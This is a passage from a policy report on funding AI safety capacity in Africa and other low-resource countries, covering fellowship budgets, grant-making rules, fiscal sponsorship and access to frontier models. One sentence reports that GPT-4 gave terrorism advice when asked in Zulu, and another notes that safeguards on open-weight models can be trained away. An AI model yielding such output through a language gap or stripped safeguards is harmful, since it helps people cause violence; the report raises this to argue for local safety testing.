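| Funder | Amount | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
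| Cooperative AI Foundation | $100,000 pledged | The fellowship |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $30,000 | The fellowship |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Not stated | The fellowship |
| Open Philanthropy | $117,000 | General support for AI Safety South Africa |
| UK AI Security Institute | $134,000 | AI Safety South Africa's research on how to evaluate models |

The table's total greatly overstates the fellowship's budget, because the last two grants went to the organisation for other purposes. Those grants still helped the fellowship indirectly, since a group with salaries already covered can take on a new programme more easily than one starting from nothing.

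AI Safety South Africa asked for further donations on Manifund in 2025. It put the full cost at about $20,500 per fellow and had money for six, which roughly matches the first two grants. Ten fellows at that price would cost $205,000, so the Survival and Flourishing Fund and smaller donors probably supplied about $75,000. The Cooperative AI Foundation had made its pledge conditional on another $35,000 from elsewhere, though the organisers expected it to waive the condition.

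Stipends took 46 percent of the budget and accommodation 10 percent. Research managers, the local staff who guided the projects, took 9 percent. Fiscal sponsorship, needed because the project's money had to pass through another charity, took 8 percent, or about $1,600 per fellow. That was twice the share for office space and computing together, though the cloud company Lambda provided extra computing time.

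The British grant is unusual here because it is government money, awarded by competition, that pays South Africans to do the kind of research a national AI safety institute needs. It may therefore have added more to local capacity than the same amount spent on visiting fellows, although the research served a British agency's programme.

### Ten fellows from eight countries

The University of Cape Town advertised 12 fellowship places in UCT AI Initiative's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025). More than 1,000 people applied, and the organisers accepted about one in 100. Each fellow received $3,000 a month, private accommodation, meals on workdays and a flight from anywhere in the world.

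The ten fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* (2026), so at least six came from outside Africa. The organisers promised that at least 30 percent would be South African, according to *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, another machine-written listing. If they kept to that, exactly three fellows were South African and one came from each of the other seven countries.

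The Cooperative AI Foundation named eight mentors, who work at places such as Google DeepMind, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Toronto. None works at an African institution. Fellows worked in Cape Town, but most of the senior people who could later recommend them for a job or doctorate were several time zones away.

The fellows studied general questions about AI rather than ones particular to South Africa. Oscar Duys and Joseph Low built Habermolt, a tool for testing whether AI agents can find out what people think and represent them faithfully in a debate. Akash Kundu studied whether AI models cooperate more with models they perceive as similar to themselves. Another fellow designed a benchmark for whether agents share private information with other agents appropriately. South Africa, like other countries, will need answers to such questions if its banks and ministries start using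 AI agents.

The fellows had some contact with local researchers. On 27 March they presented their work at Stellenbosch University, and the Policy Innovation Lab, which co-hosted the event, described lively discussion in the breaks. The project with the clearest local purpose came from Gray Manicom, a researcher at the lab, who is studying how to adapt AI models to African contexts by examining their internal workings. More than 80 guests came to the fellows' closing event in Cape Town.

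The fellowship probably built more capacity among its organisers than among South African fellows. At most three South Africans received the full training, which was designed for early-career researchers. The organisers will still be there after the fellows go home, and they now know how to select from 1,000 applicants and supervise ten projects. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* describes one of them, research manager Claude Formanek, as a University of Cape Town doctoral student who wants to develop AI expertise in South Africa, his home country.

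The international intake was also deliberate. The organisers had told donors that they wanted to make Cape Town a global hub for AI safety, cheaper than Britain or the United States and open to researchers whom those countries' visa rules keep out. A Sudanese or Indian researcher may gain a lot from such a hub, while an American or Swiss researcher has plenty of other options. Strong foreign fellows might still teach the local ones or help to attract better mentors. A donor who mainly wants good research on cooperative AI has little reason to object to the selection, but someone who wants South Africa to have more AI safety researchers has more reason to question it, because at least six places in ten went to people who were always likely to leave.

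PIBBSS is holding its own fellowship in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027 for about 20 researchers, mostly at doctoral level or above. It accepts applicants from all countries, and its announcement mentions no minimum share for South Africans or other Africans. The fellowship could bring a steady stream of visiting experts to Cape Town, but it could also serve foreigners as a pleasant and affordable way to spend the northern winter.

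### Outputs, outcomes and a fair comparison

Both programmes have produced many outputs, which are direct products such as fellows, papers, posters and events. Outcomes are the changes that follow, such as an alumnus working for a Kenyan regulator or a ministry rewriting a rule after reading a fellow's paper. A programme can produce excellent outputs without any outcomes if nobody reads the papers and the fellows would have done just as well without it.

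ILINA has run since 2022, and its clearest outcomes are its fellows' careers, the most successful of which are abroad. This is a success if the goal is to find people for AI safety, but a mixed result if the goal is to build African capacity. The Cape Town fellowship ended in April 2026, too recently to judge its effect on careers. Its organisers have written an impact report, and the Cooperative AI Foundation published a closing account in June that lists projects and mentors but no later jobs. An early sign of local benefit would be a fellow taking a post at the University of Cape Town's new African hub for AI safety, which the organisers had said was possible.

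If donors stopped funding both fellowships, Cape Town would probably keep more of an institution and ILINA would leave more African alumni. ILINA reserves its places for Africans, who can do most of the work from home and so do not have to emigrate to take part. But because the programme is mostly remote, it has little in any one place beyond a small staff in Nairobi. Cape Town's fellowship gave most of its places to foreigners, but it has ties to two South African universities and a team that also earns money from technical work.

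To measure how much of this the programmes caused, someone would need to follow similar people who did not take part. The best comparison would be with applicants who missed out by chance. If the Cape Town organisers had picked 30 applicants they considered about equally good and drawn ten by lot, the other 20 would have shown what such people do without the fellowship. Comparing fellows with all 1,000 applicants would be misleading, because the organisers chose the strongest.

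Because a lottery would be unpopular, organisers who score their applicants could instead compare the last few they accepted with the first few they turned down. These people have similar scores, so a large difference between the two groups two years later would probably be due to the fellowship. The comparison should use public records and professional profiles, because a survey would miss too many people, especially rejected applicants.

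Even a well-run comparison would be hard to interpret with numbers this small. Suppose that five of the ten fellows had research jobs after two years, against six of the 20 others. A gap at least that large, 50 percent against 30 percent, would appear by chance about one time in four if the fellowship had no effect. Evaluators would need several years of results, or results from several programmes using the same questions, before they could be confident. ILINA has run five rounds and could start by publishing how many people applied, how many it accepted and where both groups are now.

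Researchers evaluating these fellowships should record AI safety jobs abroad separately from work in African institutions or on African policy. The funder should decide, before seeing the results, which of these outcomes it wants to fund.

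## How much money reaches these countries, and by what rules

ILINA and the Cape Town fellowship have received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which publishes its decisions in unusual detail. SFF recommended $34.33 million in grants in its 2025 round. About 2 percent of that was for two groups that work on AI risk in or for low-resource countries: ILINA and the Centre for AI Security and Access (CASA), a policy group concerned with the Global South.

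### How SFF divided the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund evaluates applicants through its S-Process, short for "simulation process". Evaluators, called "recommenders", rate the value of each additional dollar to an applicant. That value usually falls as the grant grows, because a group spends its first money on what it needs most.

Suppose an evaluator has $300,000 to give in blocks of $100,000. She rates the first three blocks for a fellowship in Nairobi at 10, 6 and 2 points, and the first three for a think tank in London at 8, 5 and 1. Nairobi gets the first block and London the second. Nairobi also gets the third, because 6 is more than 5. If she had another $100,000, it would go to London.

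Tallinn rates the evaluators in the same way, by stating how much he values letting each of them direct each further dollar.

Six evaluators sat on the Main Track and three each on the Fairness and Freedom Tracks, but all twelve could assess any eligible application. An applicant's total is the sum of what the tracks recommended, so one keen evaluator can be enough to get a project funded. SFF intends this because it prefers projects that excite at least one evaluator to projects that everyone mildly likes. It also adds an artificial "mean recommender", which averages all twelve evaluators' ratings with equal weight and probably helps applicants with broad support.

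### What the two groups received

| Who recommended it | ILINA | CASA | Both | All recipients | Share for the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $203,000 | $89,000 | $292,000 | $14.97 million | 2.0% |
| Fairness Track | $79,000 | $111,000 | $190,000 | $1.80 million | 10.6% |
| Freedom Track | $0 | $0 | $0 | $13.99 million | 0% |
| Mean recommender | $87,000 | $125,000 | $212,000 | $3.58 million | 5.9% |
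| Total | $369,000 | $325,000 | $694,000 | $34.33 million | 2.0% |

Together, the two grants were about a third of what SFF recommended for the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group. But each was larger than the median of about $240,000 across the round's 88 entries. Their combined share is low mainly because there were only two of them.

The Freedom Track greatly reduced ILINA and CASA's combined share of the funding, which would have been 3.4 percent without it. SFF had expected the Fairness and Freedom Tracks to recommend $2 million to $4 million each. The Fairness evaluators had $1.8 million to distribute and gave more than a tenth of it to the two groups, while the Freedom evaluators had almost eight times as much and gave them nothing.

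The track's theme does not explain the zero very well. The University of Southern California's *Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) S-Process Grant*, a notice to the university's staff, lists free speech, privacy and private property among the round's interests. Yet the Freedom evaluators' largest recommendation was $1.56 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on extinction risk. SFF says evaluators crossed track boundaries so much that the tracks mean less than their names suggest. The Freedom evaluators may have thought other applicants would do more good, or may have known little about these two.

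ILINA had already received $210,000 of the money as a Speculation Grant, an advance that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) deducts from the final sum, so the round itself added $159,000. CASA's advance was $40,000. SFF guarantees consideration only to applicants who have won a Speculation Grant, so a group in Lusaka must persuade an individual grantor before it can be sure that the evaluators will look at its application.

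Another $9.7 million of the round was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. Neither ILINA nor CASA had one, so if nobody claimed these pledges, the two groups' share of the remaining money would rise to 2.8 percent. Applicants who accepted a pledge also got a boost in the calculation, which favours groups with other donors to ask.

A larger budget would not necessarily have helped CASA and ILINA. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) estimates where additional money would have gone. CASA would have received $20,000 of an extra $5 million, or $30,000 of an extra $15 million. ILINA is not on the list, but the list omits small increases, so it might have received something under $100,000. With $15 million more, the two groups' share would have fallen below 1.7 percent. The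 evaluators apparently thought that both groups deserved a grant but that most additional money would do more good elsewhere.

### What the 2 percent leaves out

SFF's figures are recommendations, and it warns that some may never become grants. They are also listed by recipient, which does not always show where the money is spent. For example, SFF recommended $1.01 million for PIBBSS, nearly all of it from the Freedom evaluators and nearly all as a matching pledge. PIBBSS is now running a fellowship in Cape Town, so some Freedom money may reach South Africa. SFF was also one of the funders of the earlier Cape Town fellowship, but the 2025 list, which does not include every grant, has no entry for that fellowship or for AI Safety South Africa.

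Counting all of ILINA's and CASA's money could also overstate how much reaches these countries, because some of it will pay for foreign travel, administration in the United States or staff in richer countries.

SFF is only one donor. Open Philanthropy's known grants for Condor Camp, Abungu's fellowship, AI Safety South Africa and the Buenos Aires scholarships total about $1.44 million over several years, less than 1 percent of what it committed to AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 alone. This total also omits groups such as ML4Good that run some of their courses in poorer countries.

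New money is still arriving. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants, office space and computing power at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin. The institute added a site in Cape Town in 2026. Canadian and British aid budgets pay for separate projects in Africa.

### Why the money goes through America

ILINA received its SFF grant through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), and CASA received its grant through Rethink Priorities. Both intermediaries are American charities acting as fiscal sponsors. *Rethink Priorities seeking expressions of interest* shows that Rethink Priorities was also Condor Camp's fiscal sponsor in 2023.

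A sponsor lets funders support researchers and projects that have no legal body of their own. The Survival and Flourishing Fund cannot recommend money for an individual researcher without one. Ashgro, a sponsor that specialises in AI safety, says many donors give through donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that can pay such projects if they have a sponsor. Setting up a charity also takes money and time, and might take longer than a small project itself.

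As a sponsor, Rethink Priorities also offers to employ a project's staff, run its payroll and accounts, deal with tax and help with American or British visas, according to its *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025*. The founders keep control of their project's decisions but must follow Rethink Priorities' procedures. Sponsorship also benefits donors. According to the donation page *Centre for AI Security and Access*, people in several countries, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany, can claim tax relief on gifts to CASA.

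Fiscal sponsorship usually costs 5 to 10 percent. Ashgro charges that share of a project's revenue, and the Cape Town organisers budgeted 8 percent. *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*, a notice from the research group Convergence Analysis, lists a fee of about 7 percent of spending and requires a project to spend at least $100,000 a year. A very small project, such as a single week-long course for students, would probably need another sponsor.

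At 5 to 10 percent, sponsorship of the two SFF grants would cost between $35,000 and $69,000, enough to pay seven to thirteen ILINA fellows at the 2026 rate of $5,000. The actual cost may be lower, because BERI offered its services free to university research groups in *BERI is seeking new trial collaborators*, though ILINA is not part of a university.

The bigger drawback may be the project's loss of control. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship* explains that under the most complete arrangement, known as Model A, the project is legally part of the sponsor, which owns its assets, owes its debts and employs its staff. Not every sponsor works this way, so Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) advises projects to check before signing whether a sponsor supervises closely and restricts spending or leaves more to the project.

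Sponsorship makes the first years easier for a group that wants to become a permanent African institution, but it may make independence harder. A programme in Nairobi can hire people within weeks instead of waiting for a registration certificate. However, the sponsor in Berkeley gains the experience of handling large foreign grants. When the group later asks a funder for unrestricted money, it may have few financial records of its own. A sensible compromise would be for the donor to pay for local registration and an accountant during the sponsored years.

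The sponsors and donors also belong to the same small network. By July 2022 BERI had received more than $7 million from Tallinn and more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum page *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Tallinn's money reaches Nairobi through BERI, a charity he was already supporting.

### Which countries other funders admit

Most funders accept applications from poor countries. Their rules on subject and size exclude more groups than their rules on nationality.

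Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, was open to people and organisations from any country. Groups that are not charities under American law had to pass extra checks, which could delay a grant. The funder ruled out governance work without "likely major relevance" to global catastrophic risks from AI. A study of biased lending software in Ghana would probably have been ineligible, while a study of how Ghana could help enforce a treaty on dangerous models might have qualified.

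Coefficient Giving's preferred grant size was another obstacle. It usually wanted to start with $200,000 to $2 million a year, and said that smaller projects should ideally go to other funders first. It preferred research projects based at established institutions and discouraged proposals for new organisations with broad aims. It also set a higher standard for general support, which ILINA and CASA got from SFF. Each rule is reasonable for a funder with few staff and many applicants, but together they favour an established think tank in London over three lawyers trying to start one in Kampala.

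A fellowship could instead apply to a separate Open Philanthropy programme, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, which also focused on catastrophic risk.

Coefficient Giving's 2026 call on global health and transformative AI had almost the opposite rules. It offered $10 million to $30 million, with a particular focus on the global poor, and welcomed applicants who live in poorer countries or know them well, including people new to AI. Exploratory grants could be under $100,000. Suggested projects included strengthening regulators that oversee automated hiring, and placing a small team inside a government to redesign cash payments for people who lose work to AI. These projects would add directly to a country's capacity, but the call left catastrophic risk to another fund.

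The division makes more sense inside Coefficient Giving than in a small ministry, where the same two officials might have to deal with both job losses in call centres and a model that helps criminals attack a hospital. A charity that wanted to train them for both would have to split its proposal in two. The sums also differ greatly, since even $30 million is under 3 percent of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety, security and field-building in 2026.

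Astralis Foundation took a third approach in *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals that closed in October 2026. Astralis and its partner, Macroscopic Ventures, offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. They meant countries with leverage, such as a place in the chip supply chain, capital or diplomatic weight. They named Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and also mentioned the European Union.

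All the named countries are rich. Astralis was open to other "plausibly relevant" middle powers, so someone could have made a case for India or Brazil, but probably not for Malawi.

| Funder and call | Money | Low-resource countries admitted | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | $34.33 million recommended | Nearly all | Winning a Speculation Grant; finding a fiscal sponsor if the group is not a charity |
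| Coefficient Giving, AI governance | No fixed sum | All, with extra checks | The work must matter for catastrophic risk |
| Coefficient Giving, global health and AI | $10–30 million | All, with a focus on them | The work must not be about catastrophic risk |
| Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures | About $10 million | None named; India or Brazil might qualify | The country needs some influence over AI |

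In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund kept its three tracks and added themed rounds, including ones for climate change and animal welfare but none for poorer countries.

### How funders learn what is needed

Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. In 2020 and 2023, the team surveyed people who work on catastrophic risk to find out what brought them into the field. A member of the team describes the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*.

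The 2023 survey had 329 respondents, including employees of AI laboratories, staff of research and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. The team asked them to list the four greatest influences on their careers, without giving options. Sixty percent listed at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups came first (25 percent), followed by the careers charity 80,000 Hours (20 percent) and effective altruism conferences (12 percent).

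The team acknowledges that it found some respondents through the organisations whose work it wanted to assess, and that people answering a survey from their funder may think of that funder's projects first. It also notes that the answers mostly concern 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT brought many more people to the subject.

The survey has a more basic problem for poorer countries, which is that almost everyone who answered had already entered the field or was close to doing so. A graduate in Dakar who gave up because no local university taught the subject would not be in the sample. If most respondents studied at places like Harvard and Oxford, university groups there will look effective, the funder will pay for more of them, and the next survey will find more of their members. The survey is decent evidence that university groups change people's careers, but it provides little evidence about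 whether Dakar needs such a group, a salaried job or a faster internet connection.

Coefficient Giving also paid for a study of poorer countries' needs. Rethink Priorities (2026) looked at "AI for Good", the use of AI in areas such as health, farming and education. Its researchers read the literature and interviewed 13 experts, then listed 60 barriers that projects face. They considered 23 possible solutions to four of the main barriers and judged eight likely to be promising, but they had at least medium confidence in only one, adapting frontier models to languages such as Swahili.

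Eight of the experts agreed to be named. They work for organisations such as Jacaranda Health, which runs maternal health programmes in Kenya, and Digital Green, which advises farmers. None of the eight works for a government, though some of the five anonymous experts might. Rethink Priorities acknowledged that it had spoken mainly to people whose projects were launched, so it may have missed the barriers that stopped others completely. It interviewed some critics and generalists to reduce this bias.

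The researchers thought that advising policymakers was promising over about five years, but found "no good evidence" that it works. Groups that want to train African officials on AI risk face the same lack of evidence. The researchers also estimated that aid agencies and philanthropists had committed about $33 million a year to AI for Good in poorer countries since 2017, roughly the size of SFF's entire 2025 round.

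The surveys were about careers and the interviews were about useful applications. Neither included questions for officials in poorer countries about which AI risks worry them. A funder could fill this gap cheaply by paying independent local researchers to interview 50 regulators, hospital managers and union officials in five countries. The researchers would ask open questions and not mention catastrophe until the end.

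### The case for concentrating on powerful countries

A funder could know exactly what Ghana needs and still decide to spend the money in Washington, because American law applies directly to most of the companies that build frontier models. The EU can set conditions for selling to a large, rich market, and Britain has a government institute that can test advanced models. Astralis expects that the first systems able to automate AI research will almost certainly come from the United States or China. International agreements could include other countries, but a useful one would probably need both of those governments, so it is unlikely. On this view, donors should put the United States first, then the EU and Britain, with global institutions some way behind.

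The argument can hold even if projects in poorer countries succeed more often. Suppose $350,000 gives a Washington group one chance in 1,000 of getting a rule adopted that cuts the risk of catastrophe by 1 percent, and gives a Nairobi group one chance in 20 of getting a rule adopted that cuts it by 0.01 percent. The Washington grant then reduces the risk twice as much on average. If Nairobi's chance were one in ten, the two grants would be equally good, and nobody knows these numbers to within a factor of two, or even ten.

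This is a good reason to spend most of the money in powerful countries, but a weaker reason to spend nearly all of it there. The best opportunities in Washington get funded first, so a twentieth American think tank may add less than a third African one. SFF's evaluators had to make this comparison, and they gave ILINA and CASA more than the typical recipient. But they also saw little use for much more money at either group, so their judgement does not support a large shift in funding.

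The argument also applies mainly to grants that try to change laws. For grants meant to find researchers, the power of their home government matters much less. A good mathematician from Accra can work on the same technical problems as one from Boston, often for a lower salary.

### Informal judgement and familiar people

Critics within effective altruism say that AI safety funders choose between applicants too informally. Many ordinary foundations publish a scoring sheet, which might give 20 points for experienced staff and 30 for a measurable result. Coefficient Giving says it assesses AI governance applications "holistically". It lists considerations such as track record, strategic judgement and cost-effectiveness but gives them no weights, and it usually sends no feedback at the first stage. SFF says the outcome of a round depends on who reviews it.

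Unsuccessful applicants have complained that their rejection letters contained no scores or targets, so they could not tell what to improve. This is probably a bigger problem for a group in Kampala than for one in Washington, because its staff are less likely to know someone who can explain what the funder wanted.

Some grantmakers reply that nobody can reliably estimate how much a grant reduces the risk of catastrophe, so a precise score would give a false impression of rigour. Another reply is that published targets can distort the work. If a funder counts meetings with officials, grantees will arrange more meetings, including useless ones. Each manager at the Long-Term Future Fund did score applications from -5 to +5, but the fund deliberately chose managers with different principles and had no common list of criteria. SFF likewise treats disagreement between evaluators as a strength.

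These replies are fair, but they do not explain why a funder cannot publish rough weights and depart from them when it has a reason. A five-page scoring sheet is hard to game if part of the score depends on quality, and it would let an outsider plan a realistic proposal.

Other critics say funders trust people with publications, well-known employers and friends in the movement, and so overlook people in Lagos or Jakarta who are already doing good work without pay. The cases in Africa give this some support. One of ILINA's backers on Manifund described the decision as a bet on a founder they knew. SFF's evaluators are also close to the field. Two of them, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The round recommended $1.6 million for the institute, though evaluators on a different track recommended nearly all of that.

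Coefficient Giving replies that anyone may apply and that it expects many strong applicants to disagree with its staff. The first form should take no more than an hour. A track record is also useful evidence, especially where a clumsy project can damage the reputation of later ones. But since the AI governance call closed, the funder has shifted staff time from the call to having staff identify important gaps themselves. That could help poorer countries if staff look there. Otherwise it will probably make personal contacts more important.

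Scoring sheets would not solve this problem on their own. A sheet that gave 40 points for previous grants and a well-known host institution would be transparent but still exclude most newcomers. Funders could pay scouts in Lagos and Jakarta to find promising work, and judge a sample of that work without seeing the author's name or employer.

Whether scouting or fairer judging would help more depends on how many groups applied from each country, which SFF's announcement does not include. If only three groups from low-resource countries applied in 2025 and two got grants, the evaluators were generous and SFF needs more applicants. If 60 applied and two got grants, SFF should closely examine how it chose.

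## The Centre for AI Security and Access

The Centre for AI Security and Access (CASA) looks for ways to expand access to advanced AI in the Global South without also helping criminals or hostile states. Many governments there already want this access, whereas Condor Camp and ILINA first had to convince people that AI risk deserved their time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $325,000 for CASA in 2025.

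The centre's donation page, *Centre for AI Security and Access*, lists research, diplomacy and "practical tool-building" as its methods, but gives no founders, staff or starting date. Joanna Wiaterek signs articles from spring 2025 as a co-founder, so the centre probably began around then or shortly before. She is a social anthropologist whose master's dissertation was about including the Global Majority in the United Nations' work on AI. She also co-wrote the African agenda paper by Segun and colleagues, which gives her affiliation as the Equiano Institute.

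Most of the work linked to CASA in 2025 was writing that Wiaterek did with a small group of researchers. Three of them, Sumaya Nur Adan, Cecil Abungu and Chinasa Okolo, had worked together on a 2024 white paper about the problem CASA took up.

### Why frontier states restrict access

The United States has about 75 percent of the world's computing capacity for AI, China 15 percent and the EU 5 percent, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025). All other countries, including rich ones such as Japan and Britain, share the remaining 5 percent or so. Most countries therefore have to get advanced AI from American or Chinese developers, whose governments may have reasons to withhold it.

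The main obstacle to wider access is that AI is dual-use, meaning the same system has civilian and military or criminal uses. A model that finds security holes in a bank's software can help the bank close them or help a thief get in. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) lists three other obstacles: there are no agreed international rules on access, companies see little profit in poorer countries, and many of these countries lack the schools, infrastructure and clear regulation to make good use of AI.

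They are also sceptical of the word "sharing", because it can disguise dependence, and they cite examples from other fields. Poorer countries have supplied genetic material for research in rich countries but have usually not received the resulting benefits, such as pandemic products. The United Nations called for space exploration to benefit everyone, but poorer countries have gained little from space technology.

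Governments in the Global South want more than access to AI. Wiaterek and Snoeij say that these governments emphasise sovereignty and control over AI. Lacina Koné, who runs Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, has warned of growing technological dependence on the United States and China. A cheap subscription to an American model would give the alliance's members access but increase that dependence.

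### From national models to controlled use

The white paper *Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager et al., 2024) examines how to widen access to AI while meeting the security and commercial concerns of the states that lead in it. Its options range from building a model domestically to using someone else's under controls. Adapting an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, falls between the two.

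| Option | What the country needs | Who can withdraw the model | Main security worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a national model | A large data centre, steady power, local-language data and experienced engineers | The country itself | One more state has a powerful dual-use system |
| Adapt an open-weight model | A few servers, engineers and data for further training | Nobody, once people have copies | Anyone can remove the safeguards |
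| Use a foreign model under controls | Internet access, money for fees, and staff who can negotiate and test | The developer or its government | An approved user may misuse it |

A national model offers the most control, but few countries can afford one that competes with the best. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* finds that many national AI projects lack clear funding and technical expertise. It suggests that governments work out which tasks need the most advanced AI and which need only a "good enough" model. Sorting letters sent to a tax office, for example, probably needs only a "good enough" model.

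Open-weight models have become more attractive since 2024 because they are catching up with closed ones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists among their benefits the spread of power beyond a few countries and laboratories. But a developer cannot take back a model after releasing it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* warns that people can retrain such models to get around the built-in safeguards, and that no existing regulation can contain the risk.

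The controlled option is called "structured access". The name comes from the chapter *Structured access* (2022), where it means that people can use a system without learning enough to build a modified version. The developer usually keeps the model on its own computers and lets users send it questions over the internet. The developer can then block some requests, keep records and cut off anyone who breaks the rules.

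### Structured access for clinics in Malawi

Suppose Malawi's health ministry wants 3,000 rural nurses to be able to ask an AI model about symptoms and doses in Chichewa, a widely spoken local language. If each nurse asks ten questions a day on 250 working days a year, the model has to answer 7.5 million questions a year. At one US cent per answer, the answers cost $75,000 a year.

To run an open-weight model itself, the ministry might pay $300,000 for a server that lasts four years. The server alone would cost as much per year as the whole foreign service, and the ministry would also have to pay for engineers and a generator to cover power cuts. On these assumptions, structured access is cheaper, and the ministry can start with phones and a mobile signal.

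The security controls could still cause trouble in the clinics. Anthrax occurs naturally in cattle in southern Africa, and a nurse treating a herder may need to know how it spreads. A filter designed to stop people making biological weapons might block the answer. The ministry could ask the developer to give registered nurses wider permissions, and in return let the developer check the records for signs of misuse.

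The larger danger is losing the service. The developer might raise its price or retire the model, or the developer's government might intervene. A commentator at TRT World argues that access to the most capable models increasingly depends on security classification and alliance politics. Malawi could limit the damage by keeping a smaller open-weight model as a backup for routine questions, such as standard doses of common drugs.

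### Three remedies

Adan and colleagues propose three ways to make access acceptable to both sides, and each has a fairly clear use in the Malawian case.

Interest alignment means finding arrangements that benefit both the states with frontier AI and the states that want it. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, promises help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that give up nuclear weapons. Malawi could offer a developer well-checked Chichewa data or early warning of disease outbreaks. But the countries that most need access usually have the least to trade. Wiaterek and Snoeij are most hopeful about India, which is OpenAI's second-largest market and could refuse a bad deal, whereas Malawi would probably have to accept the standard contract.

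That is one reason for participatory architecture, which means giving these countries a real part in the institutions that set the rules. Malawi alone would have little influence over which medical questions a developer blocks, but 20 African health ministries buying together might get a say, and a year's notice before the developer withdrew a model. The white paper also recommends strengthening regional bodies.

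Safety assurance means giving the supplier good reason to believe that wider access will not lead to serious harm. In Malawi this could include checking who holds each account and testing whether the model refuses dangerous requests in Chichewa as reliably as in English. These tests would protect Malawians too, so a health ministry and a funder worried about catastrophe would probably find safety assurance the easiest remedy to agree on. But it could become an excuse for delay if the supplier alone decides how much is enough.

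### The Oxford workshop

The nearest thing to a consultation on CASA's subject in 2025 was a September workshop at the Oxford Martin School with experts from the Global North and South. The workshop summary, *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), does not mention CASA or name the participants, so readers cannot tell how many were officials from poorer countries. The organisers had also decided beforehand that the question would be how to spread AI safely and fairly.

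The summary makes four proposals for the AI summit that India was about to host. India should help build a shared public stock of models, data and software that other countries could adapt, and should ask the signatories of the summit declaration to commit to open-weight models. The summit should commission a report, led by people from the Global Majority, on how AI is helping and harming their countries. Governments should use licences and patent pools to widen access, as they have for some medicines. Countries should form coalitions around particular needs, such as computing power, instead of dividing into North and South.

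The report on harms would add most directly to capacity, because governments have little local evidence. The commitment to open-weight models is harder to reconcile with the longer paper on the subject. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2025) combines redistributing economic gains and transferring technology with preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. A government can pursue all three if it supports open release for weaker models and controls for the strongest. Someone then has to decide which models need controls, and a country that cannot test models will have to trust the judgement of countries that can.

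### Advice to the Africa AI Council

The circle gave its most specific advice to the Africa AI Council, which barely existed at the time. Smart Africa had announced the council, and its steering committee approved the plan in Kigali on 3 April 2025. *40 African Nations Unite to Form AI Council* (Njoya, 2025) lists the council's areas of work as computing infrastructure, data governance, skills and industrial uses. A month later, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) urged the council to take up safety as well in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, a brief published by the American think tank Brookings.

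They proposed that the council first set up a temporary working group of African experts to draft a common African position on AI risks and represent the council abroad. They particularly wanted Africa to take part in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, where governments share information about risks.

A permanent regional task force would follow the group, checking whether AI models on sale in Africa met its safety standards and studying how AI risks affect particular countries. The paper argued that national institutions would take too long, since other proposals allowed 12 to 24 months or more. As countries built their own safety units, the task force would gradually become a place for them to compare results.

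Their case for local testing is strong. They report that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, gave advice on committing terrorism when researchers asked in Zulu, and that language models produce more false claims in African languages than in English. An American company with few Zulu speakers could easily miss such faults. They have weaker evidence for their larger claim that advanced AI will probably do disproportionate harm in Africa. They mention possible manipulation, worse wars and human extinction, but they do not show that manipulation or war would be worse in Africa than elsewhere, and extinction would be equally bad everywhere.

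The brief names ILINA as one of three existing groups the task force could build on. Abungu coordinates ILINA, but his byline mentions only his doctoral studies at Cambridge. The suggestion may still be sensible, because few groups in Africa do this work. But a council official deciding where to put the task force would want to know about the connection.

### What became of the council

Smart Africa had planned to present the Africa AI Council's 15 members at the Kigali summit in April 2025, according to Capital Business' *Africa AI Council launched to boost continental competitiveness* (2025). Smart Africa was still taking nominations for the council and its working groups in September, and announced the members on 18 November. More than 400 people had applied.

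Seven of the Africa AI Council's 15 members are ministers, from Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe. The other eight include executives from Google, Microsoft and the telephone company Orange, the Gates Foundation's director for Africa, and Vukosi Marivate, a data scientist at the University of Pretoria. None of the brief's three authors is a member. allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025) lists six themes: infrastructure, data, market, talent, investment and governance. Safety is not a separate theme, though it could come under governance.

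The council first met in person in March 2026, at a telecommunications trade fair in Barcelona. *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting* (Wolfenden, 2026) lists coordinated policy, capacity building and partnerships to speed up the use of AI, but no safety working group or task force.

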